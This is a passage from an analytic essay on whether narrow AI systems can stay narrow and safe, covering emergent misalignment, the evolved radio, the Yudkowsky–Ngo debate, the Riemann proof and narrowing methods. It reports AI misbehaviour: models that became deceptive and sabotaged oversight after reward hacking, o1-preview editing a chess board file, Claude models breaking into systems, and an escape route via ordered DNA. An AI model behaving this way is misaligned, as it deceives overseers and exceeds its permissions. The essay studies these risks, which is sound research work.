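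Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but reworded the requests so that the code was for a computer security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The misalignment seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant, since providing flawed code is helpful to students who need examples of it but not to an unsuspecting customer.

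In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and prepared correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 questions that might bring out malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. One model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme among its suggestions.

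The same thing happened to a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the wrong answers didn't simply undo the model's safety training. It also happened when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples. A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information than thousands of written answers. The researchers took this as a sign that the training was drawing on something already in the model.

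To find out what this was, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

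The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. But the same character would also recommend robbing a bank. A chess network trained on losing moves would presumably only play badly, because it has never learned about malicious people and so has no such character to strengthen.

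The persona subspace experiments from 2026 tested this explanation more directly. They found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common, and that were present before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced rates of up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made the broad misalignment worse.

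Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely related to the features that controlled misalignment in four openly available models. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

This explains why a broad change is possible, but not why training produces it rather than a model that gives bad advice only about cars. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites an earlier study's finding that a generally misaligned solution consistently achieves a lower loss on the narrow training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data as well or better while staying more aligned elsewhere.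 In the greenhouse example, the right and wrong goals had the same loss, so training did not push the system towards either one. Here the broad change seems to have the lower loss, even though the training data concern only one subject.

The misalignment may be less broad than the name suggests, however, and Zhang and colleagues call it uneven. Nearly a quarter of OpenAI's 44 test questions concerned health, and many of the others asked for advice. A model trained on bad medical advice doesn't have to generalize far to answer these badly. The models trained on flawed code are better evidence of broad misalignment, because few of the questions resembled their training data. They were less misaligned than the models trained on bad advice, although Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute this partly to differences in how they produced the training data.

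The training data were also unusually bad. When the OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was wrong. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on the main test, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A company that fine-tunes a model on sound legal advice therefore has little reason to expect a malicious model. But developers can cause emergent misalignment without teaching wrong answers. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues did so by training models to stop refusing requests in one area.

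The effects of good training can also spread from one subject to others, so developers can use such training to repair bad behaviour that spread the same way. The OpenAI researchers took the model that had learned to write flawed code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost completely removed its misalignment. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the misalignment to 0.5%, although the original problem had nothing to do with health.

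Emergent misalignment is a further reason to doubt that training on one subject produces a narrow system. Fine-tuning a model on car maintenance leaves its other knowledge in place and may also change how the model uses it. Emergent misalignment isn't a sharp left turn, though, because the model doesn't become more capable and its behaviour changes in response to bad training data.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

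In all these cases, the system already had information about things outside its task. A narrow optimizer lacks that information, but it may still be able to exploit those things. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the rate, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one.

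The method was an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error. Each design was a way of connecting ten transistors on a board full of electronic switches. The program set the switches, measured the circuit's output and gave it a score. It then combined and altered the best designs to produce the next generation. For outputs above 60 Hz, or 60 cycles per second, the score was

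*a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant and *f* is the average frequency over 20 measurements. The fraction divides the lowest measured frequency by the highest, so it is 1 for a perfectly steady output. The last part is largest when *f* equals the target of 25,000 Hz. Layzell added *a* because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Rewarding a strong output, even if it was only noise, gave the program a way to rank early circuits.

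Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits that weren't stable oscillators also scored well, by amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The 20 measurements took only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. For example, a circuit whose output stayed at 24,000 Hz during the measurements would get 96% of the maximum reward for frequency, whether it generated the signal or picked it up.

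The circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board as the aerial that a radio needs. They also used the switches, which Layzell had included only to connect the transistors. Neither the circuits nor the evolutionary program had any concept of radio or of other computers. The program kept whatever raised the score, and picking up radio signals raised it in this laboratory.

This was possible because the program tested every design on real hardware. A physical circuit can respond to anything that affects its components, whereas a simulated one can respond only to what the programmers included, and they would have had no reason to include radio waves from a nearby computer. Some of Layzell's other circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope used to measure them. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argue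 that it is practically impossible for simulated evolution to produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmers have to specify in advance how the environment can affect the circuit.

The experiment shows a weakness in judging how narrow a system is by its intended inputs and outputs. A chess engine's software determines what counts as an input, and radio waves don't. But a search over physical devices can use any effect that physics makes available to them, and the designers may not know which effects it will use.

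But the evolved radio differs from a sharp left turn in almost every other respect. Its abilities depended on the particular board and room it evolved in. When Layzell replaced the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, and a radio circuit would presumably have failed in a laboratory without computers. The circuits had no goals of their own. The fault was in the score, which didn't distinguish between generating a signal and receiving one, just as the loss in the greenhouse didn't distinguish between ripe and red. The circuits were also harmless, because they couldn't use the signals they received to affect anything outside the experiment.

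### Harmful plans from search alone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the evolved radio as an example in *Superintelligence* (2014), in response to the proposal that developers should build AI as a tool instead of an agent. The tool would search for a solution that meets some criterion and give it to a person, without acting in the world itself. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently powerful search could still be dangerous, because it might find a solution that meets the criterion in a way the user never intended and wouldn't recognize as harmful.

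Some simple arithmetic shows why the power of the search matters. Suppose that one possible solution in a million exploits a flaw in the criterion, and that any such solution scores higher than all the legitimate ones. If the program examines *n* solutions at random, the chance that it finds at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

If one in a million possible solutions exploits the flaw, the chance that a search finds at least one of them is about 0.1% after a thousand solutions, 63% after a million and 99.995% after ten million. A weak search will therefore probably return a legitimate solution, while a strong one will almost certainly return one that exploits the flaw. Searching more solutions makes the program more dangerous even though it has not learned anything new or acquired a goal.

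For example, a program might search for drugs that lower blood pressure and score them on nothing else. The best-scoring compound could also cause liver damage that appears only after ten years. The program has no information about livers and can't give anyone the drug, so the harm depends on people making and prescribing it. Clinical trials would catch many dangerous drugs, but might miss one whose effects take that long to appear. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to accidental harm from narrow systems, especially when people can't easily check the results.

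Bostrom's argument applies much less to the kind of catastrophe Soares describes, in which an AI succeeds while people try to stop it. The drug program could return a compound that also helps someone defeat organized resistance, but only by coincidence, because its score doesn't depend on how people respond. A program that could predict those responses might have no goals and take no actions, but it would no longer be narrow. The argument shows that a system can be dangerous without being an agent, which is different from being dangerous while knowing about only one domain.

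Bostrom also warned that a powerful search might begin to plan its own work. For example, it could infer that more computing power would help it find a better solution, and try to get some. It would then have an instrumental incentive and have started to behave like an agent. But the program would need to model itself as running on a computer, or else find each step by chance. Layzell's program could find the radio by chance because a small change in the circuit immediately raised the score. Acquiring computing power would probably take many steps, with no reward until the last, so a search that keeps only immediate improvements is very unlikely to complete them.

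## Whether superhuman skill in one domain requires general reasoning

So far, the argument has applied less strongly to narrow systems, but this assumes that a system can become extremely good at one thing and stay narrow. Yudkowsky and MIRI doubt this. If they are right, a company that set out to build a superhuman medical researcher would end up with a general reasoner, and all five premises would apply to it. Ngo thinks AI can do some very difficult work before it becomes a general reasoner, and the two sides disagree mostly about how much.

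### Red cars and blue cars

In item 8 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that the best and most easily found methods for solving the problems we care about also solve problems we don't want an AI to solve. His example is a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Nobody can build it, because whatever it learns about steering a red car works just as well in a blue one. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that developers could try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars. It would still be able to drive them, so its safety would depend on its alignment rather than its narrowness.

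The example is persuasive because a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it. Most pairs of skills differ more than driving a red car and driving a blue one. Chess and shogi are similar games, yet each AlphaZero network plays only one of them, so item 8 can't hold for all neighbouring skills. The question is whether designing drugs and outwitting governments are as closely related as driving red and blue cars, or only as closely as playing chess and shogi.

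Yudkowsky thinks people tend to underestimate how much a skill depends on general reasoning. Someone who doesn't know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine a self-contained skill, but people prove theorems with much the same mental equipment that their ancestors used for chipping handaxes and dealing with each other. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* similarly defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution never selected them for either. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead to the opposite mistake, because we tend to lump two abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

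The human example also gives item 8 less support than it seems to, because it shows a specialized skill emerging from varied demands. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators and manage allies and rivals, and the brain shaped by these demands later turned out to be capable of mathematics. Item 8 needs the reverse, in which a system that has practised only mathematics becomes able to manage rivals, and no animal has developed that way.

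### Does practice in one domain improve reasoning in others?

Experiments with language models have tested this directly, with mixed results. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simple arcade games such as Snake to train a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. The model got better at math questions about pictures and at questions from a range of academic subjects, although the games contained no equations or worked solutions.

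*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models given extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other domains. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone and found that the effect on other abilities depended heavily on the training method. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while copies trained to imitate worked answers often lost some of their general abilities.

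These results support item 8 less than they seem to. All the models were general before the experiments began, so the extra training may only have made them better at using abilities they already had, for instance by getting them to check intermediate steps. Training on Snake is very unlikely to have taught them geometry. A real test would train a new network on a single domain, then measure whether it learns a distant one unusually fast. Examining a trained chess network isn't enough, because a network that takes in only chess positions cannot show any broader ability it may have.

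In the 2021 conversation, Ngo also suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of a month-long project, which would make it useful but poor at long schemes. Yudkowsky pointed to TransformerXL, a language model that trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens but could handle about 4,000. The tenfold extension didn't surprise Ngo, but it shows that a limit in the training data needn't limit the system to the same degree.

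### How medical facts reveal a larger world

In its 2025 note on medicine, MIRI gives a different reason to think that an AI can't stay narrow. It argues that the highest levels of medical skill require general ability, rather than producing it as a by-product. MIRI describes the facts of medicine as "shadows cast by a larger world", and argues that an AI can't keep improving at medicine forever without starting to make inferences about that world.

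For example, suppose a system learns only from patients' records, with every mention of daily life removed. It finds that a blood-pressure drug works less well on two days in every seven. Nothing in the body has a seven-day cycle, so to predict the drug's effect more accurately, the system has to model a hidden cause that makes patients miss their tablets on those days. It has then begun to model how people live, even though it doesn't have the word "weekend".

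A system makes an inference like this only if it improves the system's score, and the possible improvement varies between subjects. Proteins fold as they do because of physics, so a theory of human behaviour would do little to improve a protein predictor. MIRI itself ranks subjects by how soon they would make an AI dangerous, placing programming, AI research, human psychology, game theory and the prediction of individual people before medicine. It would not train even a physics-only system on ordinary physics papers, because they reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them.

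MIRI's claim is about what happens eventually, and MIRI doesn't specify how skilled a medical AI would have to be to become a general reasoner. It allows that a carefully restricted project might find cures for cancer before the first warning sign, though it thinks almost nobody could run one safely. So someone could accept everything MIRI says about shadows and still expect a lot from narrow medical AI.

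### Why hard research might need a planner

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*, base their argument on what doing research is like. They wrote the paper at MIRI, but the views are their own. They consider AIs that could dramatically speed up work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Their benchmark is a thirtyfold speed-up, which means the AI does about 97% of the work (1 − 1/30).

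Barnett and Gillen call a task "hard" when very few of the possible courses of action succeed, people can describe the result they want but not the steps, the AI has to do things it never trained for, and the work requires a wide range of skills. Their examples include the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They don't count writing a fairly simple program as hard, and they accept that an AI can do such work usefully and safely.

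A team looking for a cancer cure will run into obstacles that nobody predicted. As in the argument for learned search, training can't prepare a response to every one, so the AI has to hold on to the result it is after and work out a way around each obstacle as it appears. Barnett and Gillen call a system that does this approximately consequentialist, and they describe its goal with a formula:

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ *ε*

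MI stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Here *a* is the system's early actions, *s* is the state of the world later on, *g* is whether the system achieved its goal, and *ε* is a small number. The formula means that once you know the later state, you learn almost nothing more about success from the early actions. Checkmate is a goal of this type because the final position shows whether White won. The final position doesn't show whether White obeyed a rule like "never move the queen before move ten", so obeying that rule is not a goal of this type.

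People usually try to restrain a system with rules about its actions, like the one about the queen. Barnett and Gillen think simple rules of this kind fail against a good planner. For instance, a system that is banned from making false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

Barnett and Gillen's reasoning makes a stronger case for planning than for breadth. The Sokoban network and Leela both plan, and neither can do anything outside its game. Barnett and Gillen bring in breadth by treating the need for a wide range of skills as part of what makes a task hard. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a designer of fusion rockets who must test the steel and perhaps renegotiate with the supplier. It is less obviously reasonable for mathematics, where every obstacle to a proof is mathematical. They note that a mathematical AI would have to explain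 very complicated results to people, and might have to invent new notation. But if a computer can check the proof, nobody has to understand it to know that the theorem is true.

### What narrow systems have already done

Ngo's case begins with the success of narrow systems in chess, Go and protein folding. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo expected such successes to continue through superhuman theorem-proving, programming, many office jobs and many types of scientific research.

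Protein folding is a particularly good example because Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory measurement. Yudkowsky uses this to show that people underestimate superintelligence. It shows at least as clearly that they overestimate how much intelligence a problem needs, because AlphaFold 2 models only molecules.

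Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model GraphCast (2023) learned from 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast ten days. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures, without solving the physics equations that conventional systems rely on.

Provers are a more complicated case. AlphaGeometry (2024), also from Google DeepMind, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the average gold medallist would solve about 26. Its language model was trained only on 100 million computer-generated examples, with no ordinary text, so both its training and its output were narrow. But AlphaProof, which handled algebra and number theory at the 2024 Olympiad, started from a pre-trained language model. In 2026 the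 best-known results came from companies that build general models. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a language model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and that OpenAI released about 700 significant results at once in October.

Specialized systems did well where they could train on an enormous number of examples with known answers. A weather archive records what weather followed any past conditions it covers, and a program can generate unlimited geometry problems. Item 11 of *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody can risk a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology. For a task like that, a system has to use skills it learned on other tasks.

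Yudkowsky could also accept the protein and weather models without changing his position. In the conversation with Ngo, he gave three reasons why science is more dangerous to automate than formal mathematics: people have to judge the results because no computer can check them, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it usually has to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. He allowed that an AI that only studied observations it did not help produce might be safer than an active scientist, though more dangerous than a theorem prover. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast both work from observations that people collected, so their success is little evidence about whether a narrow system could run a laboratory.

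### Difficulty and entanglement

Ngo also considered the argument that anyone searching for an AI able to produce a plan for curing cancer would probably end up with a dangerous agent, and asked whether it would hold for other tasks. The full list of nine was beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument is plainly wrong for chess. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to grant it for the galaxy. The argument is worded the same way for every task, so its defenders need to explain why it would hold for later tasks when it fails for earlier ones.

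One reply was that the danger depends mostly on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Six tasks might be placed as follows:

| Task | Difficulty | Entanglement with the world |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a chess grandmaster | Low for current programs | None: only the board matters |
| Predicting protein structures | Moderate | Low: the system studies measurements and changes nothing |
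| Forecasting the weather | Moderate | Low: the system observes, and people act on the forecast |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Very high | None: only the proof matters |
| Founding a billion-dollar company | High | High: customers, staff and rivals all react |
| Curing cancer | Very high | High: the work needs experiments, patients and manufacturers |

Entanglement matters partly because it makes a goal harder to state. Chess has an exact test of success, but designers of a system for curing cancer would have to specify everything they want left undamaged, or check the effects of each proposed step before anyone carried it out.

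People can rely less on a finished plan that they read before acting when each step depends on earlier results. Suppose a research programme consists of 20 successive experiments, each with three possible results that call for different next steps. A complete plan would need 3²⁰ final branches, or about 3.5 billion. In practice, decisions have to be made as the results come in, and the AI has to make them if people can't do so well enough.

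Ngo accepted that chess and curing cancer differ on these axes but objected that the axes don't show where the danger begins. He asked why it wouldn't begin at tasks half as difficult, or ten times as difficult, and nobody had a convincing answer. Difficulty is a poor measure anyway, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of human reasoning until a program that could only play chess mastered it.

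The axes describe tasks rather than systems, and a system can be more entangled with the world than its task is. Chess is isolated when Stockfish plays it, but o1-preview could edit the file that stored the board. Ngo's question was about the first AI able to do each task, and that system might be much more capable than the task requires.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Proving it was one of the few tasks on which both sides had taken a position in advance. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would not be surprised if something proved it before the world ended, and Ngo guessed that a safe system could prove it.

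Yudkowsky and Ngo had different theorem provers in mind. Yudkowsky thought a shallow system might prove a theorem only slightly out of human reach, such as the *abc* conjecture in number theory, by memorizing vast numbers of proof patterns from self-play and searching very deeply. Ngo imagined a system that understood mathematics better than people do and perhaps understood nothing else. Yudkowsky objected that people pursue goals when they do mathematics, proving one result in order to reach another, but granted that an outer search procedure like AlphaZero's might supply the direction without any ability to reflect. He also expected superhuman theorem-proving to take longer than other superhuman skills to turn into an ability to take over the world.

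On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that was found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a series of checks on all 175,187 files, one of them with an independently written checker, and found no errors.

Yudkowsky and Ngo both thought such a proof could come before any catastrophe, so the fact that it did doesn't favor either position. It is evidence against the view that a result this deep would require an AI already beyond human control. Claude found the proof without anything like the hardware in a scenario Williams recalls from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

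But Claude is a general model that also writes software and gives advice, so the proof doesn't show whether a system confined to mathematics would have succeeded. The leading companies put most of their effort into general models, so a general model was likely to solve the problem first, whether or not it required general reasoning. To find out whether a narrow system could solve it, someone would have to train a prover on mathematics alone, with comparable computing power, and give it the same problem.

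Alpöge also supplied some of the direction for the proof, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to his patient prompting of an unreleased model. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steering the work toward the real problem, after which Claude pulled far ahead.

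A general model plausibly had the advantage because its training covered more areas of mathematics. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. Alpöge's account mentions a technique from a related problem and tools from several other parts of number theory. A language model's training data includes papers on all of these, whereas a prover trained only on formal proofs would be limited to the mathematics that someone had translated into Lean. The breadth that helped may have been breadth within mathematics, together with the ability to read English. MIRI expects that a specialized system would also learn about people by reading the papers they write.

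Explaining the proof was a separate task, as Barnett and Gillen's remark about mathematical AI would suggest. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a guide for human readers. The second version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. The Lean files establish the theorem without the guide.

People disagree about what the proof implies for other domains. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" and compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so an AI could solve the hardest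 problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Williams's version is less reassuring than it sounds, because programming and AI research are near the top of MIRI's list of dangerous subjects and both offer plenty of results that a computer can check. An AI whose mathematical skill extended only to those two fields could still help to build a more general successor.

### Better at science than at seizing power

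Ngo takes a position between the two extremes. Ngo doesn't expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by current standards, but hopes it will be comparatively bad at seizing power. Ngo argues that evolution did a great deal to make people good at gaining status and influence over others, but very little to make them good at science. An AI trained mostly on science would have the opposite emphasis, so it should match Einstein at physics well before it matches the best politicians at politics.

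Suppose, for illustration, that a system's skill at any task is its general ability plus a bonus from training, and that curing cancer and seizing power each take a skill of 100. Scientific training adds 30 to science and nothing to seizing power. The system could then cure cancer once its general ability reached 70, but could seize power only once it reached 100. Between those two levels, people could use it to cure cancer while it was still unable to seize power.

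Yudkowsky agreed that the science would be easier in a broad sense, but said that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how much they can improve one without improving the other. In the example, scientific training might also add 20 to skill at seizing power. The cure would still come at 70, but the threat would come at 80, shrinking the window to 10. Ngo accepted that the window closes eventually, because a system with enough general ability could take power even if that were its weakest skill.

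*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) argues that we are in a window where AI can do superhuman research but can't yet act independently across the wider world. Claude worked on the proof for weeks without trying to steal someone else's solution or persuading Alpöge to choose an easier problem. Snider concludes that the sharp left turn didn't happen, and that a similar system might be able to automate safety research.

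There is little evidence for this. Snider relies largely on the fact that no one reported misconduct, and admits that Alpöge would probably not have noticed if Claude had talked its way out of the task. Only months earlier, other Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security exercises. A reader who replied to Snider suspected that present alignment would fail the first time a superintelligence was strongly motivated to get around it, and a proof in Lean gave Claude no such motive. Another reader asked how weeks of independent research differed from the autonomy that supposedly hadn't arrived yet.

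Snider may be right about the window, but calls the order of events a coincidence, since the companies are also training their models to act in the world. Ngo's argument assumed an AI trained in science, whereas today's general models learn psychology, programming and game theory along with mathematics.

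## How to build a system that stays narrow

Fine-tuning a general model can't produce an AI that knows medicine but not psychology, programming or game theory. The model would keep its other knowledge and might start to misbehave in unrelated areas. A developer has to keep the unwanted subjects out from the start or remove them afterwards in a way that lasts. In its 2025 note on medicine, MIRI describes how someone might attempt the first approach, although it opposes the attempt. Researchers have tested both approaches in language models, but most of their experiments remove one subject and keep everything else, while a narrow system needs to keep one subject and remove everything else.

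### MIRI's procedure

MIRI imagines an international research centre that is the only place on Earth allowed to develop frontier AI. It has unlimited time and instructions to stop at the first sign of danger. The work would go roughly like this:

1. A weak AI reads medical papers and rewrites their ideas and findings as bare facts in a special-purpose language.
2. Developers train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it never reads about the larger world, human psychology or how to reprogram itself.
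3. They make the new AI larger and more skilful with great caution, and call off the project at the first warning sign.

Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points, that 14 of the 60 patients dropped out because they worked night shifts, and that the study ended early when its grant ran out. The rewritten version would keep the drug, the dose and the 9 points, and leave out the night shifts and the grant. It is harder to decide whether to keep the number of patients who dropped out, because anyone judging the result needs it, but it also reflects people's decisions. This is a small example of MIRI's claim that medicine eventually requires reasoning about the wider world.

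The third step depends on recognizing a warning sign, which MIRI describes only as the kind that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, already showed routinely. That sets a very low threshold, but a project would need a much more exact definition.

MIRI lists subjects that would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would, including programming, AI research, psychology, game theory and decision theory, which helps a system reason about its own goals and their long-term implications. MIRI doesn't rank them, but its reasons for caution fit premises 4 and 5. A system that understood psychology and game theory could foresee how its operators would respond if it resisted them, and one that could program might be able to act on the computer it runs on. Withholding programming only delays the danger, because a powerful enough system could work it out for itself, as people did. MIRI describes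 every piece of knowledge and every new level of skill as a safety burden. The developers would estimate each burden and look for a combination of knowledge and skill that kept the total low enough but still produced useful medicine.

MIRI expects the resulting AI to need fairly general abilities to predict events and steer toward results, so it would not be narrow in the strictest sense. The aim is to keep it below the level at which it would work out game theory and programming for itself and think about outsiders who might shut it off.

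MIRI opposes the project mainly because it doesn't trust the people who would run it. It says it would trust about ten people at most, and that governments shouldn't just take its word for who they are. According to MIRI, AI companies respond to a warning sign by trying fixes until the sign disappears, and then continue. Because researchers rarely understand why an AI misbehaves, a fix can remove the symptom and leave the cause, and repeating this favours AIs that hide their problems. Someone with more faith in institutions would still have to answer MIRI's technical objection that an AI grown too large would probably develop its own goals even if trained only on medical data.

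### The exception in Yudkowsky's 2023 article

Yudkowsky had mentioned a similar idea in TIME in March 2023, in an article calling for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that if he had infinite freedom to write laws, he "might carve out a single exception" for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. They could not train on text from the internet, and their training would have to end before they "start talking or planning". He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban at all, so the passage describes something he might tolerate rather than a proposal for biology-only AI.

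The ban on planning makes the 2023 exception stricter than MIRI's later procedure, because a system probably can't steer toward results without planning. A protein-structure predictor would qualify for the exception, but an AI that ran a long programme of experiments to cure cancer probably would not, if Barnett and Gillen are right that such work requires a planner.

The same article that exempts biology also uses it to explain how an AI could escape its computers. Laboratories will make proteins from DNA sequences that arrive by email, so an AI with internet access could have them build artificial life. A biology-only AI might know which sequence to send, but if its training data were clean, it would not know that email or laboratories existed. The exemption relies on that ignorance, which does little to stop a person who knows how to order DNA from asking the AI for a dangerous sequence.

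### Why a narrow skill may need broader training

Restricting the training data can also prevent a system from learning the skill its developers want. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle. A small network receives 64 ones and zeros and must determine whether certain digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Four extra digits indicate which task to do, but the network has to learn which of the 64 digits count for that task. Each of four simple tasks uses a different set of four digits, and the hard task uses all 16 of those digits.

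When training included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. When it included only the hard task, none of the 40 had learned it after 2 billion examples.

There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, so a new network has almost nothing to learn from on the hard task. A network that has already learned the four simple tasks only has to combine their answers. Michaud and colleagues think that in the successful networks, one layer works out the simple answers and the next combines them. Networks with a second hidden layer did learn faster and more reliably.

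This somewhat supports the view that the best specialists will come from broad training. But the extra training that helped was all on parts of the hard task. By analogy, a medical AI might need chemistry and statistics, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would need game theory. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

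### Extracting one skill from a general model

If broad training is unavoidable, developers could train a general model and then extract the skill they want. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways to do this, pruning and distillation. Pruning deletes the parts of the general model that matter least to the skill, usually followed by some retraining. Distillation trains a small new network to imitate the general model's outputs on the chosen task.

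Pruning worked better in both of their realistic tests. One was recognizing handwritten even digits, where pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons or less data than distilled ones. The other was predicting Python code, for which they pruned a version of Meta's Llama model with about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

However, a small network isn't necessarily narrow. When networks had learned two separate hard puzzles, pruning them to solve only one often left the other skill partly recoverable, because the two skills shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues then added a stage of training that pushed whole groups of connections toward zero unless the wanted skill needed them. After this, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

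The digit and Python tests didn't measure what else the pruned networks could do, so nobody knows how much unwanted ability remained in these realistic cases. Discouragingly, after enough retraining, deleting random parts of the Llama model worked as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. If Python skill had been located in particular parts of the model, random deletion should have done more damage.

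Michaud and colleagues connect the problem of building a narrow system to uncertainty about how a general model's intelligence is structured. If it is a big collection of separate mechanisms, developers should be able to transfer the relevant ones to a narrow system. If it is a single algorithm, which is close to what Yudkowsky believes, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

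### Withholding knowledge during training

Filtering removes a subject from the training data before the model can learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

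Filtering whole documents is crude because a news story about growing vegetables in water may contain half a sentence on food poisoning, and the filter has to keep or discard the whole story. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

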